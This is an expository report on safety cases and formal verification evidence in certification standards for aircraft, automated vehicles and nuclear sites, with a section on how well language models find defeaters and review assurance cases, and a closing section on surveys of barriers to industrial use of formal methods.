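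Controlled experiments on reviewers are rare, but *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It analyses two experts' ratings of the same defeaters. The experts scored three parts of each defeater from 0 to 2: what was wrong, where, and why it mattered. For an argument about adaptive cruise control, they gave the same score for "why" in 42 of 75 cases (56%), close to the roughly 57% expected if each had assigned their own mix of scores at random.

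Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was slightly negative. The highest value across six comparisons was 0.44. Kappa was low partly because both experts gave most defeaters the top score for "why", which made chance agreement likely. But the experts still disagreed in 33 of 75 cases on a three-point scale, so an argument's success in review may depend a good deal on who reviews it.

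### The Nimrod inquiry and confirmation bias

The critics' best evidence is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. It caught fire soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

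The Nimrod Review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed over its part. The inquiry also found that QinetiQ had not done its job properly as independent adviser.

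The inquiry also shows that a finished safety case can do harm by persuading managers that somebody has dealt with the hazards, so they stop looking for hazards themselves. Formal evidence could strengthen this effect, because a correct proof of one part may make readers less likely to question the rest.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, even among careful engineers. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away evidence against it, and engineers writing a safety case set out to show that their system is safe. Leveson would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe, as they would in a good hazard analysis. She also found little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

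Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one and that better ones are possible. Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases instead of abolishing them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. Assurance 2.0 addresses Leveson's criticism more directly by requiring engineers to search for defeaters and to build counter-cases, which are arguments that a claim is false.

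This would probably help, but a team that already believes its aircraft is safe can still write weak defeaters and dismiss them. The search for defeaters is more convincing when the people doing it gain nothing from approval, like the red team that attacked the HACMS aircraft. A critic could also say that a method should be judged by how ordinary companies use it, including those in a hurry. Researchers would need accident rates for similar systems developed with and without safety cases to settle the argument, and no such comparison appears to exist.

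Bloomfield argues that the struggle to produce a good assurance case can be useful in itself, because it forces engineers to understand their system. If so, a company that buys a finished case or generates one automatically may lose much of the benefit.

### Language models as writers and reviewers

Researchers have tested language models on several parts of assurance-case work, and the search for defeaters looks the most promising. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a study of 171 defeaters that a model wrote for two industrial assurance cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. About 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why. About 5% had errors too serious to repair, such as irrelevance.

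In a separate test, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their assurance cases. About 30% of the defeaters came only from the model and 23% only from people, so the two found more together than either did alone. Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless in this role, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt instead of false confidence. That is true of each one, but reviewing many false defeaters takes time that engineers could spend on real problems.

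Omissions are more dangerous. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in claims from an engineering project's report. The models found many of the same general risks, such as unsound tools and wrong assumptions about hardware. They also found the type of defeater he considered most important, but missed the specific defeater. He warns that two models may share blind spots because they learned from similar data, and that reading their output can be "somewhat addictive" and displace thinking.

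Models can also change the meaning of a claim when they translate it into logic. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro formalise 285 claims from real safety cases and then translate them back into English. About 35% matched the original and 52% kept its meaning, but 13% lost or changed it. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Comparing the two English versions reveals this kind of loss, but would miss an error that the model carried into both translations, such as recording a threat assessment as adequate when the claim was only that somebody had performed it.

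Some language models had trouble producing an assurance case in the right format. In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct failed in 84 of 100 attempts, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never failed. The test checked only whether the files had the required parts, not the quality of the arguments.

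Yu and colleagues used four language models to review four published assurance cases, producing 960 reviews based on Kelly's four steps. The models' comments were often useful, especially when the prompt contained detailed instructions and an example. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, averaged 1.95 with the most detailed prompt, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). But every model sometimes reported problems that didn't exist and missed real ones.

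One assurance case, for a pump that delivers painkillers, had two goals labelled G3. Only one had supporting evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked support. All four models also missed some duplicate labels and unfinished goals, which an ordinary program could list reliably. When the models scored the quality of the arguments, their agreement was close to chance, with kappa values between −0.16 and 0.15.

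The study has no error rate in the usual sense because the researchers had no list of the real flaws in each case. A single co-author rated all the reviews. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make such ratings more consistent by training a classifier to score defeaters as experts do. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels. The classifier learned mainly from defeaters on which the experts had agreed, and its score measures how well it matches their ratings, not whether those ratings were right.

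*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviews 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. Only eight described a test of how well the idea worked, and several of those tests compared a model's output with small examples from academic papers, which the model might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that performance on such examples extends to full safety arguments. They also ask whether a checklist of common defeaters would help engineers as much as a model does, and note that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, with unknown error rates.

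Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much more capable and probably make fewer errors, but the weakness in the test methods remains. A better experiment would insert known flaws into complete assurance cases and compare the number found by people alone, by a model alone, and by both together. The flaws should include duplicate labels as well as problems that require knowledge of the machine to detect, such as the delayed braking message.

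### What formal evidence can establish in an assurance case

With sound tools and a deductive argument, an assurance case can establish that a model has a stated property and that the top claim follows if every premise is true. Tests and reviews can give good reasons to believe many of the premises. The rest are judgements, such as that the model includes everything relevant, the hazard list is complete and the remaining risk is acceptable, and the case can only make these explicit. For the warehouse robot, it can show that the safety claim depends on a message arriving within 0.1 seconds and on the robot never moving backwards, but someone still has to check that the robot itself meets these conditions.

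## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

The owner and a public authority usually both have to accept the evidence for an aircraft, a driverless car or a machine on a nuclear site, and the authority can keep the machine out of service if it isn't satisfied. A warehouse owner can largely decide alone whether to accept a robot's assurance case.

Authorities take two broad approaches. Some use a standard that lists objectives for the development process, and the developer must show that the project met each one. Civil aviation authorities assess software this way. Other authorities require a safety case, in which the developer chooses the evidence and argues that it is enough. British nuclear sites need a safety case, and the United Nations has made one central to its new rules for automated driving.

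When a standard lists objectives, the developer and the assessor know in advance what evidence is required, but a proof saves the developer work only once the standard allows it to replace other evidence. A developer can include a proof in a safety case from the start, but can't be sure how much weight the assessor will give it.

### Objectives and levels for aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in late 2011. Authorities accept it as one way, but not the only way, to comply with their rules. Cofer (2012), in a talk titled *DO-178C*, points out that the authority certifies the aircraft, considering its software as part of that decision, and doesn't certify software by itself.

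Developers first work out what could happen if the software failed, which determines its design assurance level. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for failures that could cause serious injuries, C for a significant loss of safety margin, D for an annoyance to the crew and E for no effect. Higher levels have more objectives to meet. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, counts 66 at level A in DO-178B, the previous edition. Cofer notes that the standard gives no explicit rationale for assigning objectives to levels.

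The objectives follow a chain of documents. For a hypothetical drone that must stay inside a site, a high-level requirement might be that the software commands a turn when the drone is less than 50 metres from the boundary. A low-level requirement specifies one function, which takes the drone's position and returns "true" if the distance is below 50 metres. Programmers write source code from the low-level requirement, and a compiler turns that source code into executable code. At each step, engineers must show that the new item complies with the one above it and that every part of it traces back to something above. These checks aim to ensure that the software implements its requirements and does nothing else.

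Engineers verify most of the chain by review and analysis, but they verify the executable code mainly by testing. They write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the drone turns back if it is near the boundary and heading outwards, or if its operator recalls it. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In the first test, the drone is near the boundary, heading outwards and not recalled, so it turns back. The second test changes only "near" to false, and the third changes only "outwards" to false. The drone doesn't turn back in either. The fourth test adds a recall to the second, and the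 drone turns back. If the requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities. They add that since 1992 nobody had attributed a fatality to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. That record excludes deaths caused by wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor reading, much as its designers had specified. Engineers use DO-178C to check software against its requirements, and other standards to decide what those requirements should be.

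### When a proof can replace a test

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternate method", and developers had to persuade the authority to accept them. Airbus managed this for the A380, although Joyce says it was apparently "not a trivial matter". DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, now gives developers a recognised way to use formal analysis for a few objectives or for most of the verification evidence.

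Cofer lists three general conditions. The notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and meaning. The developer must document why the method is sound. The developer must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor's readings or the behaviour of the processor.

The formal model must also be conservative, meaning that anything true of the model is true of the thing it represents. In Joyce's example, input x switches a power supply on and input z switches it off. A third input, y, can also switch it on, but the engineers want to leave y out of the model. If they delete it, the model implies that the power stays off after z until the next x, which is false. A conservative model would allow the power to come on at any time while it is off. Engineers could no longer prove anything about how long the power stays off, but they could still correctly prove that it stays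 on after x until the next z.

Many useful models do not meet this condition. Joyce observes that engineers often build models that are deliberately not conservative, because such models are good for finding faults. A counterexample from one of these models can lead engineers to a real bug, but a passed check on the model cannot replace a test.

Structural coverage needs a substitute because a proof does not execute the code. Moy and Ledinot describe four activities that take its place, which for the drone might look like this:

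- **Cover:** Engineers prove each requirement and justify each assumption, for example that the position is accurate to within five metres.
- **Complete:** They check that the requirements specify an output for every input. If one requirement covers distances below 50 metres and another covers distances above 50, a tool can find the gap at exactly 50.
- **Dataflow:** They check that outputs depend only on the intended inputs. The turn command should not depend on the camera's temperature.
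- **Extraneous code:** They look for code that no requirement calls for, such as a function left over from a trial.

The check for completeness is limited because, according to Moy and Ledinot, formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. For example, if nobody thought of losing the satellite signal, the requirements may not mention it. The search for extraneous code must use review or non-formal analysis because, they explain, any practical formal tool for this job would miss some cases, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools.

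Before DO-333 came out, Joyce worried that engineers had no practical way to detect unintended functions with formal tools, and so might have to do almost as much testing as before. The drafting committee had also concluded that it was impractical to combine proofs and tests to establish coverage of a single component, so engineers had to choose one or the other.

Even the most thorough use of formal methods leaves some testing to do, because most proofs about source code do not cover timing or hardware faults. These proofs also hold for the compiled code on the aircraft only if the compiler preserves the proved property, and the developer has to show that it does.

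### Proof in aircraft projects

Airbus replaced unit tests with "unit proof" for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and military A400M. During detailed design, engineers write each function's requirements as a contract in logic. A theorem prover later checks the function's C code against that contract. Engineers also review the contracts by hand to confirm that they specify every output in every condition, and they analyse the compiler's output.

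Airbus still tests the assembled software against its informally written high-level requirements, and it also tests timing and hardware behaviour. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, partly because the proofs are easy to rerun during maintenance.

Dassault Aviation's experiments on flight-control software for its Falcon jets give a clearer idea of how much work formal verification can save. The engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions, most of them limits on a value. Doing this by hand took about one person-month per release. An automatic analysis of value ranges proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting this up took about a person-month, so it saved no time on the first release but about a person-month on each later one.

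These accounts come from people who worked for the companies or built such tools, and neither includes a controlled comparison of costs. Airbus's experience is still good evidence that authorities accept proofs, because aircraft containing the proved software have entered service.

NASA commissioned *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, to show developers and authorities what evidence under DO-333 could look like. The report applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the autopilot. Abstract interpretation is a form of static analysis that calculates a safe overestimate of a program's possible values. The report connects the results to DO-178C's verification objectives. Cofer and Miller say it is not meant to represent a complete certification effort, so it shows how a developer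 might present proofs rather than how an authority would judge them.

Cofer's talk applies the same reasoning to software that manages the windows on a cockpit display. Engineers used a model checker on 563 properties of five subsystems, one of which had about 1.5 × 10³⁷ states, and found 98 errors. They were checking low-level requirements, written as Simulink models, against high-level requirements. Independent reviewers had already checked each formula against the English requirement it expressed. Engineers then generated the source code automatically and tested it conventionally. The proofs could therefore have met objectives near the top of the chain, but they didn't replace any tests of the code. Cofer adds that the model checker would have needed qualification.

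### Qualifying a chain of tools

If engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it by other means, they may have to qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330. The amount of work depends on the software level and on what could go wrong if the tool had a bug. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* reproduces Cofer's table of the tool qualification levels (TQLs):

| Kind of tool | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
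|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that could put an error into the software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Verification tool whose results also justify dropping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Verification tool that could only miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

TQL 1, the strictest level, requires a tool's developers to work about as rigorously as developers of level A flight software. At TQL 5, users mainly have to define what they need the tool to do and test that it does so in their own setting. A model checker that could miss an error but not introduce one needs only TQL 5, even for level A software. It may need TQL 4 if engineers also use its proofs to justify skipping another activity, such as a separate check for arithmetic overflow.

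Qualifying one model checker at TQL 5 may be affordable, but a chain of research tools would be harder to qualify. The inspection rover's requirements passed through FRET, CoCoSim, Kind 2 and the solvers that Kind 2 relies on, while Event-B had its own provers. If a project relied on all their results, each tool would need its own requirements, tests and version records, and the translations between tools would need evidence too. A new release could mean repeating much of this work. University groups change their tools often and seldom have a reason to keep such records.

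NASA found little experience to draw on because formal tools had rarely gone through qualification. *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, by Bush, Bhatt and colleagues, simulated the process for Java PathFinder, a model checker, and CodeHawk, a static analyser. It also investigated ways to reduce the risks of chaining such tools together. Later applicants can copy the simulated qualification packages, but these do not count as approval of either tool.

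### Checking each proof instead of the tool

Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* explains that engineers can replay a model checker's counterexample, but most model checkers give no supporting evidence when they report success. For a successful result, Kind 2 can produce a certificate that a separate program can check.

To prove by induction that the rover's battery is never empty, Kind 2 may have to search for a stronger property. The certificate supplies this property, so the checker only has to confirm that it holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it implies the battery is never empty.

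*Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, by Mebsout and Tinelli, describes how the model checker Kind 2 produces proof certificates. Kind 2 extracts a property stronger than the one being verified, removes unnecessary parts, and uses an independent solver to turn the argument into a formal proof. It also checks the translation from the input language into its internal logic by proving that two independently produced translations behave the same way. This check would miss a mistake common to both translations.

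Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues compared the two routes in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. They produced a qualification package for the model checker Kind 2, then showed that a qualified certificate checker could verify Kind 2's certificates instead. With the second route, engineers could upgrade or replace the model checker without qualifying the new one, provided the certificate checker accepts its certificates.

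*Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* calls full certification of a model checker unrealistic, because modifying the tool is complicated and fully detailed certificates do not scale well. It proposes a compromise in which developers formally verify some parts of the model checker and have the other parts produce proofs. For the rover, someone would also have to justify CoCoSim's translation from Simulink, which happens before Kind 2 receives the problem.

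### Why learned components do not fit

Every part of DO-178C's chain assumes that people wrote the software from requirements. A neural network may have a top-level requirement, such as a minimum accuracy, but its designers can't trace a weight of 0.37 in the fourth layer to that requirement. Training set the weight to that value because it worked well in combination with thousands of others.

Code coverage is also not a meaningful measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a test that gives a wrong answer can exercise as much code as one that gives the right answer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Unexercised code can therefore not be used to find untested behaviour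 in a network, as it can in ordinary software.

DO-333 doesn't solve this problem. A network verifier may well be sound, but the supplement's completeness check requires a specified output for every input, and nobody can write such a specification for images of pedestrians. Networks such as those for ACAS Xu are more promising because they imitate lookup tables, so engineers can compare every advisory with a reference.

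### The draft standard for machine learning in aircraft

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International has worked since 2019 on a standard to fill the gap, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would add a stage for the learned component between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Developers would treat the trained model and the data processing around it as a single unit for assurance. They would have to set its requirements, manage the quality of its data, train and verify the model, and then show that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in the laboratory.

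The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic systems, but only a narrow range of machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described a first issue that applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples before use and do not change in service. The first issue goes no higher than DAL C, so developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. A network whose error could destroy a pilotless aircraft would therefore be outside its scope. A second issue is to cover further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

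The committee's first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The publication target was then June 2026, but in December 2026 EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to publish supporting information, examples of use and an analysis of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA can both influence the draft, but they began from different positions. EASA wanted general guidance before it approved any applications. Its concept papers introduce "learning assurance", planned activities to find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the component performs well enough on new data. EASA will initially accept only components at level C or below that were trained offline on labelled data. It also refuses to lower a component's assurance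 level merely because it is part of a larger system. Designers who pair a network with a verified backup would need to justify any reduction through the system's safety assessment.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small network that replaces a slower conventional algorithm for recommending a cruising altitude to the pilot. It was only level D because the pilot is free to ignore it. Collins submitted information on the network's design and operating conditions, its training data, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted this as the basis for a method of compliance. The project was a sensible first case because errors would have little effect, but for the same reason it offers limited guidance on a network that flies the aircraft.

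EASA also worries that ED-324 will come too late for rulemaking task RMT.0742, which follows from the EU's AI Act. The delay since June 2026 makes this worry more reasonable. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It would prefer evidence about the model's measurable characteristics, such as precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input.

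Formal methods could help address the FAA's interest in sensitivity, because network verifiers can bound how much the output changes within a region of inputs. EASA has explored this possibility with Collins. EASA's April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, finds that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the objectives in EASA's guidance. The demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, the same kind of problem that Collins supplied to the verification competition. Ground staff use the estimates to plan maintenance, and the network does not control the aircraft. EASA doesn't recommend particular tools in the report, and says the methods need more work before they can handle models with many inputs.

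A later FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), is no more optimistic about current practice. It calls for new standards and certification processes for AI, and for more research on how to monitor systems as they run. It also evaluates run-time assurance, in which a monitor intervenes when a learned component behaves incorrectly. The project ended in September 2024, so the report does not cover later progress in AI.

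### The United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two parallel sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is also for countries with other systems, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing written before the vote, explains that each country implements the global regulation through its own rulemaking.

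Neither permits driverless cars on every road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported after the vote that the regulation would take effect in about a month. However, an official United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still lists No. 185 as a draft. It becomes a regulation only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest date is around the end of January 2027.

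The rules combine a safety case with several fixed requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the global version. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case that the vehicle can handle the whole driving task. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicle's performance and report problems. UN News adds that the management system is subject to audit, simulation tools must meet credibility criteria, and the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

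The assessor also runs or witnesses confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance would let assessors choose scenarios after studying the safety case, including situations outside the system's intended operating conditions. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for known tests. In another proposal, the Commission says that no single measure of test coverage is enough and suggests combining coverage of road conditions, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules.

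The summaries of the two regulations and of the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* do not mention formal verification. A safety case could still include a proof, for example that the planner never chooses to enter a junction against a red light. This would help show that the system meets the requirement to obey traffic rules, but the manufacturer would still have to do all three kinds of test.

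In-service monitoring can provide evidence that proofs and approval tests cannot. A fleet soon covers more miles than any test programme, so rare failures and false assumptions are more likely to appear. But monitoring finds them only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Unless somebody records the assumptions behind a proof, engineers may also never connect a report of unusual braking on a wet road to the assumption it disproves.

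The details are still changing. In January 2026, China's representative said the country's own regulation would build on the global draft by adding more detailed provisions. The working group responsible for the rules has asked for three more years for further work on subjects that include safety-case requirements and in-service monitoring.

### Four standards for road vehicles

Manufacturers also use industry standards, partly to show courts and regulators that they followed good practice. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, and grades risks from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. For verifying software units, it recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D, but "highly recommends" tests based on requirements at every level. A developer can therefore meet the standard without proofs, and one who has proofs would normally be expected to test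 as well.

ISO 26262 treats tools somewhat differently from DO-330. Engineers consider whether an error in the tool could affect safety and how likely another step is to catch it. If that is very likely, they don't have to qualify the tool. This suits a chain of research tools better because independent tests can catch the errors, but engineers then have to keep those tests in the process.

A vehicle can be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". For example, the Uber car failed to predict that Elaine Herzberg would cross its path, even though its sensors worked and its software ran as written. Engineers following the standard look for conditions that could trigger such failures, improve the design, and test known and unknown scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Formal analysis can help with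 the known scenarios, but it can't show that the list of scenarios is complete.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI in vehicles. It covers the data, training and monitoring of a learned component and calls for an assurance argument about the component's safety. Formal verification can support that argument, for instance by showing robustness in a particular region of inputs, but the specification does not require it.

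UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many hazards and topics for the developer to consider, but mostly leaves the choice of methods open. Developers can use a proof as evidence if they can explain which claim it supports and why the model resembles the vehicle. Of these standards, UL 4600 is probably the easiest to use with a toolchain like the rover team's. The developers could argue for the toolchain directly, without first finding a place for it in a table of recommended methods, though an independent assessor could still reject their argument.

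### Nuclear sites

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that its safety case is adequate. Analysts produced formal evidence for the Sizewell B power station before it opened in 1995, using the static analysis tool MALPAS to compare the code of its computerised reactor-protection system with the specification. That system shuts the reactor down when certain readings pass their limits, which makes it far easier to specify than a robot that finds its own way around a store.

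The regulators have published less about autonomous machines. In September 2024, the ONR and its US and Canadian counterparts issued a joint paper on principles for AI. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers how to manage an AI system according to its degree of autonomy and the consequences of its failure, as well as human factors and the system's life from design to deployment. According to a briefing by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024), the paper also recommends existing safety and security engineering principles and covers how to document an AI system's safety. CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper sets out neither requirements nor guidance, although the headline calls it "guidelines".

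Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that their method for the nuclear patrol robot agrees with these principles on points such as modularity, risk management and continuing oversight. One of them works in regulatory support at Amentum, so the comparison is informed. But a method can agree with broad principles and still produce inadequate evidence. The published model contains an error that lets the robot keep moving after half of the critical readings. A regulator examining the robot's safety case would have to consider that error, and could not determine from the principles whether the rest of the evidence was enough.

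The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Domain | Instrument | Status | Role of formal evidence | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C with DO-333 and DO-330 | In use | Can replace some reviews and tests, on stated conditions | Do not fit, because engineers cannot trace them to requirements |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December | EASA is exploring proofs of stability and robustness | Offline supervised learning up to DAL C in the 2025 draft |
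| Roads | UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, open to objections until late January 2027 | Could support the safety case, but tests remain compulsory | Assessed as part of the whole driving system |
| Roads | GTR No. 26 | Approved in June 2026, takes effect through national rules | As for No. 185 | As for No. 185 |
| Roads | ISO 26262 | In use, second edition from 2018 | Recommended for the two strictest levels | Written mainly for conventional software |
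| Roads | ISO 21448 | In use since 2022 | Optional | Covers poor performance without a malfunction |
| Roads | ISO/PAS 8800 | In use since 2024 | Optional support for the assurance argument | Its main subject |
| Roads | UL 4600 | In use since 2020 | Allowed wherever the safety case can justify it | The safety case must cover them |
| Nuclear | UK, US and Canadian principles on AI | Published in 2024, not binding | No formal requirement | Broad principles only |

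## Surveys and interviews on the barriers to adoption

Even where an authority accepts proofs, a company's use of formal methods depends on what its engineers can do and what its managers will pay for. Austin and Parkin analysed 111 questionnaires about barriers to adoption in the early 1990s. Many of the obstacles they recorded, such as unfamiliar mathematics and resistance to new processes, remained almost three decades later, according to Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*.

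### Three surveys from 2013 to 2020

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports on interviews with 31 people from nine US aerospace organisations. The US Air Force paid for the work. Davis asked an open question about what was holding formal methods back and sorted the 120 answers into nine categories. Education drew the most comments, with 27 from 20 people, followed by tools and then the "industrial environment", which covers staff changes, contracts and schedules.

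Some answers were specific to aviation. Interviewees commented four times that formal methods earned no credit towards certification, and three times that the authorities were reluctant to change. They also worried that authorities in different countries might not agree on the credit, and that certification based on formal analysis might not stand up in court. DO-333 was still new, so the complaints about credit may be out of date. The survey is weak evidence of what authorities think, because only one interviewee worked for the FAA, while 11 worked for Davis's own employer, Rockwell Collins.

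Gleirscher and Marmsoler ran an online survey from 2017 to 2019 and received 216 responses, about half of them from people who had used formal methods in industry. They asked respondents to rate seven known obstacles. Of those who gave a rating, 67% called scaling up to large systems a tough challenge and 52% said the same of skills and education. Keeping proofs up to date came last, at 37%. People who planned to use formal methods less in future complained most about the tools. The researchers advertised on mailing lists and professional networks, and estimate that about 1% of the people they reached replied, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already cared about the subject.

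Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 prominent experts to answer 30 questions for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 did. Respondents could choose up to 12 limiting factors from a list. They most often chose engineers' lack of training (71.5%), followed by academic tools that nobody maintains professionally and poor integration into the design process (both 66.9%). Only 26.9% chose high cost without immediate benefit, and 13.1% thought that other approaches to software quality work better. One would expect these answers from people who have spent their careers on formal methods. The experts disagreed on who should develop professional versions of the tools. About 36% chose industry, 38.5% chose universities, and the rest chose another answer.

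### Proofs that break when the code changes

More recent interviews show more clearly what goes wrong in practice. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. Deductive verification means proving that a program's code meets its specification, either step by step in a proof assistant such as Isabelle or with an automated verifier such as Dafny. The researchers asked each person to describe a success and a failure, then to say which parts were hardest and what prevents wider use.

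The need for expertise was again the most common barrier, raised by 19 of the 29 interviewees. But 12 also mentioned the work of maintaining proofs, which had hardly come up in earlier surveys. When programmers change a function, they may also have to change its specification, the hints that guide the verifier, and the proof. Eight interviewees described proofs that break for no obvious reason after a small edit elsewhere. This can happen because automated solvers search by rules of thumb, so a harmless change can alter the search and keep the solver from finding a proof. Changes to unverified code can do more damage, because they may violate an assumption behind a proof without causing any tool to report an error.

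Companies therefore get conflicting advice. The interviewees recommended starting verification early, while the design can still change to suit it, but they preferred to verify code that has stopped changing. Robot software seldom stops changing, and even the hypothetical inspection rover went through several designs during a single study.

Some interviewees praised automation and ten wanted more of it, but 16 complained about speed, and some lost patience after ten to thirty seconds. Nine called automated verifiers black boxes. When a proof fails, the fault may lie in the program, the specification or the solver, and users often cannot tell which. To help the solver, users hide irrelevant facts or add intermediate steps, which brings back some of the manual work that automation was supposed to remove. Ten said counterexamples would help.

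Fifteen participants found it hard to explain their work to people outside the field. One said that engineering teams had rejected automatically generated code because "no human would write this."

The sample leans towards researchers. Twenty-one of the 30 interviewees worked in universities or the public sector, 14 were mostly doctoral students, and 17 helped develop tools they used. However, 27 of the interviews covered industry projects. Because the questions were open, the counts may also miss some problems. For example, the 17 people who did not mention upkeep may still have had trouble with it.

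Surprisingly, upkeep ranked last in the earlier survey but high in these interviews. The reason may be the kind of method studied. Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked about formal methods of every kind, including model checkers that engineers can just run again, whereas Brugger and colleagues interviewed people who maintain annotations and proofs by hand. Inexperience does not explain the difference, because practitioners in the earlier survey also gave upkeep fairly low ratings.

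### Users of a commercial tool

Verum Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded control software, hides most of the proof work from its users, who include engineers at Philips, Thermo Fisher and the chip-equipment maker ASML. They describe components and their interfaces in a language that resembles ordinary programming. Dezyne translates the description for a model checker, looks for deadlocks and forbidden states, and generates C or C++ code. In an example from *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), Dezyne takes a few seconds to prove that a cruise controller never operates the throttle while the driver is pressing a pedal. The proof assumes that the pedal sensor and other outside components behave as their interfaces describe, which Dezyne does not check.

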